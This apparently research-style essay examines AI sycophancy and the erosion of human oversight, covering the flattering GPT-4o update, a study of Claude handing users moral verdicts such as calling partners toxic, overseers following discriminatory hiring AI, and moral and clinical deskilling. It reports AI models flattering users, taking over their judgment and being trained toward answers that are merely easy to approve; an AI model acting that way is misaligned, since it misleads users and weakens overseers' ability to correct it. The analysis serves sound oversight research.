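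The public noticed the problem quickly. OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

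The public soon objected to a model that users had liked in the trial. The trial may have hidden the objections, since a few people who strongly dislike a model have little effect on its average rating. In public, the same few people can persuade others by showing them a ridiculous answer. People may also recognize flattery more easily in someone else's conversation than in their own.

The quick reaction is only partly reassuring, because the version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy, according to The Decoder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and that it understood them as no person ever had. These users were delighted, so their emails did not look like reports of a fault. The public apparently tolerated a milder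 form of flattery for weeks before taking three days to reject the blatant form.

This is a single case, and it is well known only because people noticed the fault.

### Moral verdicts in conversations with Claude

Conversation logs also include exchanges that nobody complained about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

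The researchers looked for conversations that could distort people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A conversation could distort value judgments if the user handed moral judgments over to the AI. They rated this potential as moderate if a user regularly asked for moral verdicts, such as "tell me if I'm a good person", and severe if a user systematically outsourced moral judgment, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

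Severe cases of this kind made up about 1 in 2,100 conversations, according to Anthropic. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. Mild cases were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each of the three kinds of distortion.

Roughly 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

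Sharma and colleagues examined 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments. Users nearly always asked directly for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?" Claude most often responded by judging someone's character. In one group of severe cases, it called users' partners toxic, manipulative or narcissistic and told users to leave them. Users rarely pushed back, but did so somewhat more often when Claude was making decisions for them or writing their messages. Like the father in the care-home example, the partners never saw the conversation and could not correct the user's account.

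These findings don't show that Claude's verdicts were wrong. Some partners are abusive, and a friend who heard the same story might have given the same advice. Sharma and colleagues measured whether people handed over their moral judgments, and they were concerned about judgments that did not fit the user's own values. By that standard, a user could be harmed by accepting a wise verdict without thinking, but not by working out a cruel one for himself.

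In this sample, the researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a moral judgment that conflicted with the user's own values. They could detect such a case only if the user revealed it in the same conversation, for instance by expressing regret, so they would have missed users who never noticed the conflict or noticed it only after the conversation ended.

The study also covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a thumbs-up more often than average. This fits the laboratory findings that people rate flattering answers highly. However, each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that asked for their own view first.

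When a conversation contained signs that a user had actually made a distorted value judgment or acted on bad advice, ratings were well below average. This result is partly built into the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret, and people who regret following advice will naturally rate it poorly. It is therefore only limited evidence that people approve of such advice until they recognize what is wrong with it.

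Developers can train AI systems with a reward model instead of directly on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They created 360 prompts to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select among them. The selected answers took over the user's judgment about as often as answers chosen without the reward model. On these prompts, it would neither correct this behavior nor make it much worse, as training on raw user ratings might.

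All the rates depend on how well Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations. Its ratings were within one severity level of a person's more than 95 per cent of the time, but this is easy to achieve on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

### Overseers who knew that the AI discriminated

Unlike chatbot users, who mostly make decisions about their own lives, overseers in banks and personnel departments make decisions about other people. The European Union's AI Act relies on such overseers to protect fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. Researchers seldom get to observe this work. Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in hiring, says in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that real hiring data are almost impossible to access because they are so sensitive.

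The most relevant evidence therefore comes from an experiment, not from observing AI in use. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre led. It belongs in this section because its participants were professionals in a simplified version of the role that the law requires.

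The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to give back to the lender. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

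Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third received recommendations from a fair model, and a third received them from a generic one.

The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each of an applicant's characteristics affected the recommendation, so these overseers could see when the AI had marked a woman down because of her gender. They were still as likely to follow the generic models as other overseers were to follow the fair ones.

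Overseers in both groups often went against the AI. Even when it gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. But the generic models still influenced decisions enough to change the overall result. Professionals without AI tended to favor women, those with a fair model treated men and women about equally, and those with a generic model discriminated against women. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair models did not remove the existing nationality bias.

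These overseers knew about the error because the researchers had told them, and unlike OpenAI's testers, they had the power to act on it. Their motives may explain why they did so little. Most would have earned more by always following the AI they had, whether it was fair or generic. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, people put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation.

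Managers rejecting real applicants might take discrimination more seriously than these participants did, since applicants in the experiment stood to lose only a few euros. But those managers would also have employers to please and less time for each decision. The EU Policy Lab, part of the Joint Research Centre, concludes that individual oversight is not enough and that organizations should also monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

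### Whether overseers should commit to following the AI

Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that in some situations people should give up the power to override AI recommendations. He holds that people who use AI advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice just when it would help them most. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he could not resist the Sirens' song, and Himmelreich argues that people who know this weakness in themselves should likewise commit in advance to following the AI. If they don't, others may make the commitment for them.

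Suppose a loan officer handles 100 applications, 60 easy and 40 hard. On her own, she gets 95 per cent of the easy ones and 50 per cent of the hard ones right. The AI gets 90 per cent of the easy ones right. She decides the cases that seem easy herself and follows the AI on the rest. The table shows how many applications she gets right.

| AI's accuracy on hard cases | She recognizes every hard case | She mistakes half of the hard cases for easy ones | She always follows the AI |
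|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 87 | 82 | 84 |
| 60% | 81 | 79 | 78 |

If she can recognize the hard cases, she does best by using her own judgment on the rest. If she can't, she should commit to following the first AI but not the second. Her bank can find out which kind of AI it has by waiting to see who repays their loans, but nobody can check advice about care homes this way because there is no agreed record of which verdicts were right.

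An overseer who commits to an AI because it is accurate can end up with one that discriminates. In the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues, the generic models predicted applicants' performance with about 91 per cent accuracy but discriminated against women, while the fair models were about 85 per cent accurate. These figures may be too high, since the researchers did not set aside separate data for a final test.

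Himmelreich's advice to commit in advance would have worked better with the fair models, because it would have prevented some overseers from overriding them to suit their own preferences. But somebody would first have had to decide that a fair model was worth some loss of accuracy, which is also a moral judgment. Committing in advance moves the moral judgment from the individual case to the choice of AI, where a mistake affects every case.

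*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives some support to his claim that people misjudge their own competence. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked difficult questions, which they could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, but nearly twice as confident. When the researchers rewarded right answers and penalized wrong ones, people with access to the AI followed it less and declined more often, but they still declined much less often than people without it.

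These participants trusted the AI too much, which is the opposite of the mistake that worries Himmelreich. A commitment to follow it would have made them wrong on every question. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that the AI got wrong, so this is little evidence of how often such a commitment would backfire in practice. It does mean that poor self-knowledge alone is no reason to defer, because the right remedy depends on how reliable the AI is.

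People could still make useful commitments about narrower kinds of moral error. Researchers can measure how well an AI checker finds contradictions, or omissions that people acknowledge once someone points them out. If the checker finds these better than reviewers do, a reviewer could promise to reread any answer it flags, even if the answer looks fine to her. She would not have to accept the checker's result.

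A promise to accept every verdict would also keep people from correcting the AI, because overseers who aren't allowed to disagree have little reason to look for faults. Mitchell and colleagues warn that overseers might even lose the ability to find them. A developer could keep some independent judgment by having other people review a sample of the decisions, without the power to change them.

### Responsibility when the AI narrows the choice

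Organizations want human overseers partly so that a person is responsible when something goes wrong. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how restricting overseers' choices affects this. They had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. One group could choose any of the six, while for the others a simulated AI disabled some actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, so all participants experienced a failure.

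People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than people in the other groups. They also felt they had known less and done less to cause it. People with two available actions felt about as responsible as people with six.

Over the first nine emergencies, people with only one available action chose correctly more often than people with several. Cutting the number of available actions from six to four or two made no clear difference to accuracy. So in this experiment the AI improved decisions only when it left people with no real choice, which was also when they felt less responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should still require a human overseer in such a case.

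An overseer who has promised to follow an AI is in much the same position as someone who can take only one action. If she feels less responsible for the outcome, she may also put less effort into checking the AI's reasons or reporting its faults. The experiment did not test this. Its participants probably had little experience flying drones, their decisions had no real consequences, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible.

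Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that rejection was not a meaningful option, because doing nothing could not save the drone. Someone who reviews moral advice before it reaches the user usually has a better alternative. In the care-home case, the reviewer could hold back the answer and have the chatbot ask the daughter what her father wants.

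## Evidence on whether unaided moral judgment declines with AI use

A reviewer can hold back a bad answer only if she can tell it is bad. If relying on AI for moral advice makes people worse at judging for themselves, fewer of them may notice the fault in the same care-home answer each year. Philosophers call it moral deskilling when people lose, through lack of practice, the ability to make sound moral judgments unaided.

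### The argument from practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor took the word "deskilling" from sociologists, who used it for what automated machine tools did to skilled machinists. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) makes a four-step argument about soldiers.

1. Acting well takes skill as well as good intentions. An honest person has to know whom to tell the truth, when and in what way.
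2. People acquire this skill through repeated practice, at first with guidance from someone who already has it.
3. Automated systems take over the tasks in which people would have practiced.
4. People who don't practice either never develop the skill or lose it.

Vallor thinks keeping a human supervisor over an automated weapon doesn't remove the risk of losing moral skill, because the supervisor needs that skill too. *Deskilling dilemma* extends the worry to medicine, where doctors who rely too much on AI may become less prepared to recognize when its suggestions conflict with a patient's interests or values.

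Vallor doesn't claim that automation always has this effect. She notes that computers freed many office workers from filing and copying to do more demanding work, and that people in the 1920s wrongly feared the telephone would ruin our capacity for moral interaction. She treats deskilling as an empirical question whose answer depends on how people use the technology.

The third step is less certain for chatbots than for drones, because a chatbot doesn't keep the daughter away from her father the way a drone keeps the soldier away from the battlefield. People have also long asked friends and priests for moral advice, apparently without losing the ability to think for themselves. However, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) warns that people may lose a single narrow skill by always delegating it first. Chatbots are good at listing considerations,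 so people may well delegate that first. A reviewer who can't list considerations will struggle to notice when a chatbot leaves one out.

The second step also has a weakness, because practice works best when people find out how well they did, and moral decisions often give little feedback. The daughter may therefore lose little by asking a chatbot instead of deciding alone. But she would probably have talked to her brother, who would have told her what she had forgotten. If the chatbot's reassurance makes that conversation seem unnecessary, she loses a good source of correction.

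### Whether individuals or institutions lose the skill

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor treats military virtue as a special kind of virtue that people can learn only in war. If military courage is just courage in a military setting, soldiers can learn most of what they need elsewhere in their lives. His example is Hugh Thompson, whom Vallor cites as a model of military virtue. Thompson was the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing troops to stop the My Lai massacre in 1968. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in a family that valued integrity and denounced racism, his time as a boy scout and his involvement in the Episcopal church.

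By the same reasoning, someone who rates AI answers all day could maintain her moral judgment through family life and friendship. Hovd's argument is a strong reply to Vallor about weapons but a weaker one about chatbots, because people also ask chatbots about their families and friends, so the everyday practice Hovd relies on could itself decline.

Hovd also argues that the more likely danger is technology changing what an institution can do. A basketball player can become less effective when the league changes its rules, even though he plays exactly as before. Likewise, a conscientious official may be unable to act well in an organization that no longer gives her the time or authority to do so. Hovd thinks professionals' loss of ethical knowledge is mostly harmless if their institution keeps that knowledge in its procedures and technology.

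OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o update fits this account. Some testers sensed a problem, but the company's approval process gave their doubts too little weight. An institution can also compensate for skills its members have lost. If a developer requires reviewers of family advice to record whether the answer included a question about absent relatives, they will catch the care-home omission even if few would have thought of it themselves. But someone still needs the skill to write that requirement and to notice omissions that no procedure covers yet.

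### AI that asks questions instead of answering them

AI might also strengthen moral judgment. The *TWCF Project Description*, which sets out research at the Australian National University on handing moral decisions to machines, asks how AI could be adapted for moral "upskilling". For example, a chatbot could question the user before giving any verdict. It might ask the daughter who else the decision affects, what her father has said about it, and what would change her mind. She would then do the reasoning herself, with the chatbot's help.

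However, a good question can point out considerations she would otherwise have to notice herself. If the chatbot asks what her father wants, she practices weighing his wishes but not remembering to consider them. In a better exercise, she would list the people and considerations that matter, and the chatbot would then show her what she left out. It could offer fewer hints over time. This would give her both the practice Vallor argues is needed and feedback, although the feedback would be only as good as the chatbot's moral judgment.

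### Research on moral judgment

The most direct test of moral deskilling would measure people's unaided moral judgment before and after months of AI use, and compare the change with that in similar people who did not use AI. The experiments on moral advice in earlier sections only measure what people think shortly after reading the advice.

In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) mapped 937 papers, with searches up to August 2025. They report that work on moral deskilling consists mostly of conceptual arguments and narrative reviews, with a few systematic reviews. The one classroom study they describe in this area found a modest link between AI use and students' development, which they consider consistent with AI displacing human contact and reflection. The study did not fully randomize who used AI, so other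 differences between the students could explain the link.

The review covers only harms, so it can't show whether AI does more harm than good. It also does not assess the quality of each study. Of the 584 empirical papers, only 21 were specifically about AI, and these relied heavily on self-reports. Self-reports are a poor measure of moral deskilling because someone who has stopped noticing omissions won't know how many she misses.

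### Research on reasoning and learning

Studies of learning are less direct evidence, but there are more of them. Žnidarič and colleagues describe a large meta-analysis in which ChatGPT improved learning overall, though performance tended to decline when students used it for a long time or let it replace their own thinking. In another meta-analysis, AI produced large average gains, but the effects were smaller or negative for higher-order skills. Judging a moral argument is probably closer to those skills than to memorizing facts. Both results suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it.

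*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) mentions an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less neural engagement than people who wrote without AI. This is weak evidence of deskilling, because people can use a skill less while AI helps them and still have it. To measure a lost skill, researchers have to test how people perform without AI.

Researchers have studied automation's effects on skill for longer in aviation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that automation leaves pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If moral reviewing follows this pattern, reviewers might still argue fluently about a fault someone else pointed out, but become worse at noticing faults themselves. The comparison is only a rough guide, because pilots have instruments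 and failures in flight are clearer than moral errors.

### What happened to doctors' unaided detection

Clinical skill is furthest from moral judgment, but researchers can measure it well. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

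The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

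The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou considers differences between the patients a major concern. She also points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

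Two of the study's other results fit poorly with a simple loss of skill. On days when the doctors had AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below the rate before AI was introduced. After adjustment, the difference could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if the patients or the workload had changed. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination also stayed the same, which critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* find hard to reconcile with deskilling. Advanced adenomas are rare, though, so the study could have missed a substantial change in how many the doctors found.

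*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
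|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' unaided detection hardly changed, although the result doesn't rule out a drop of about 5 points. AI had not helped them, so they may never have relied on it. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better without it than before they had used it. An aid that points things out may improve people's work without teaching them to do it alone, and the same worry applies to a chatbot that asks the right questions for them.

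Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the drop in the Polish doctors' performance could be temporary. They were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the Polish doctors were probably failing to use all of their skill, rather than having lost it in three months after decades of practice.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) also found no decline in unaided detection over three years at one Japanese center that had AI in half of its rooms. Doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide some deskilling. A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths, because in the same data doctors working without AI found more large adenomas and more than twice as many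 invasive cancers. The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between the patients might also explain this. A checker that flags many small faults in a moral argument could similarly distract reviewers, for example by drawing attention to the argument's tone when the argument has left out someone affected.

Together, the three studies make a lasting loss of detection skill look less likely than the Polish result alone suggested. They are weak evidence of how quickly moral judgment might fade, because the daughter can't check what she missed the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma.

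### How weaker reviewers could produce weaker models

A modest decline in people's judgment could have a large effect on an AI system trained on it. In the earlier model of preference training, a sound answer loses to a flawed but somewhat better written one (e = 0.7) unless at least about 29 per cent of raters notice the flaw. If the share who notice fell from 35 to 25 per cent, to use invented numbers, training would switch from favouring the sound answer to favouring the flawed one.

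| Share who notice the flaw | Votes for the flawed answer | Flawed answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 45.5% | 14% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 73% |

The last column assumes that the model initially gave the two answers equally often, and that training follows the votes as strongly as in the earlier example with λ = 0.1. The vote share moves by only 7 points, but it crosses 50%, so training now favors the answer it used to discourage.

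Mitchell and colleagues argue that such a decline could reinforce itself. They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails. In their account, out-of-practice reviewers approve more flawed outputs, developers treat the approvals as evidence of success, and training makes outputs easier to approve. The next reviewers then have even less reason to look closely.

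Reviewers could also get less practice at noticing faults after the model is trained. In the earlier example, they caught 55 of 100 flawed answers before training but would catch only about 12 of the 45 that remained afterward, which gives them less than a quarter as much practice. A reviewer who notices so few flaws may reasonably conclude that the model has become reliable and stop checking.

The cycle could also slow itself down. If flawed answers become much more common, reviewers will see more of them, and some people will begin to notice and complain, as they did when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. This is less likely when the flaw is an omission, because readers can repeatedly miss what an answer leaves out.

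Mitchell and colleagues present the cycle as a possibility, and their evidence concerns its separate parts, such as people's preference for agreeable answers. The cycle also doesn't require anyone to lose a skill, because a tired reviewer who approves whatever reads smoothly gives the same feedback as one who can no longer recognize a flaw.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their view. One is that the mental effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that search engines return results for people to evaluate, whereas AI agents take actions and ask people to authorize them, often faster than anyone can follow. They also cite self-reports of declining attention and the brain study of essay writers, but neither measures whether people have lost a skill, so the objection remains serious.

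Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but note that a reviewer needs critical judgment to use an explanation, which can itself mislead her. A further objection is that better-aligned models will need less oversight. They reply that preference training can't replace good oversight if it learns from the approvals of people who no longer oversee well. This reply is weaker against methods that don't depend on ratings, such as training on carefully written principles, although people still have to notice when the principles fail.

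### Never learning, losing and not using a skill

Reviewers might miss the care-home omission for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A young reviewer who has always asked chatbots for moral advice may never have learned to think about absent relatives. An experienced social worker may once have done so automatically but lost the habit. Another may still be able to do it, but trust the chatbot or be too tired to try.

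| Problem | What would help |
|---|---|
| She never learned to look for absent people | Teaching with many cases, and feedback on what she missed |
| She has lost the skill | Regular work without AI, and refresher training |
| She has the skill but doesn't use it | Breaks, fewer answers to review, and rewards for finding faults |

*Ontological deskilling* describes accounts of how medical trainees who delegate work to AI miss out on repetition and correction. Trainees who never had that practice need teaching, and concentrating harder won't make up for it. An ethics course would do little for an exhausted reviewer who already knows what to look for. Moral exercises might therefore help overseers who never learned the skill or have lost it, but would probably do less for those who lack time.

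Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both lost skills and declining attention. Reviewers would regularly do their underlying task without AI, rotate between tasks and take enforced breaks. Employers would also plant known errors in the AI's output and respond to missed ones with a break, a rotation or retraining. To choose the right response, an employer would need to know why the reviewer missed the error. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to evaluate performance. Reviewers who fear this may start flagging everything, so employers should count false alarms too.

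Planted errors also need to stay equally hard to find over the years. If a developer takes them from each new model's answers, reviewers' scores might fall because newer models write better, even though the reviewers' judgment hasn't declined.

### A study that could tell them apart

Researchers could randomly assign new and experienced reviewers to spend six months with or without a chatbot that gives moral verdicts. At the start and the end, all of them would review sound and flawed answers without AI. Each test would use new cases, and the flawed answers would contain planted omissions of equal difficulty.

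At the end, the reviewers would take two versions of the test, one after an ordinary day's work and the other when they were rested, had plenty of time and were paid for accuracy. The researchers would vary which version came first. They should not hint that a person might be missing, because that would give reviewers part of the answer. The table uses invented numbers again to show the d′, the measure of how well reviewers tell flawed from sound answers, expected under different explanations.

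| Reviewers | Start | After six months, ordinary day | After six months, rested and paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, without the chatbot | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| New, and the chatbot keeps them from learning | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Experienced, without the chatbot | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Experienced, and they lose the skill | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Experienced, and they stop using the skill | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

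New reviewers who fail to learn might show no decline, so a study without a comparison group would miss that failure. Rest and money might also improve everyone's scores a little, which is another reason to compare reviewers with and without the chatbot under the same conditions.

The study would need about 325 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 35 to 25 per cent in the share who notice a flaw, if each person judged one flawed answer. It would need fewer if each person judged several. Keeping people away from chatbots for six months would also be hard, so researchers could instead give the second group a chatbot that asks questions and withholds its verdict. This would also test whether questioning helps people notice more flaws on their own.
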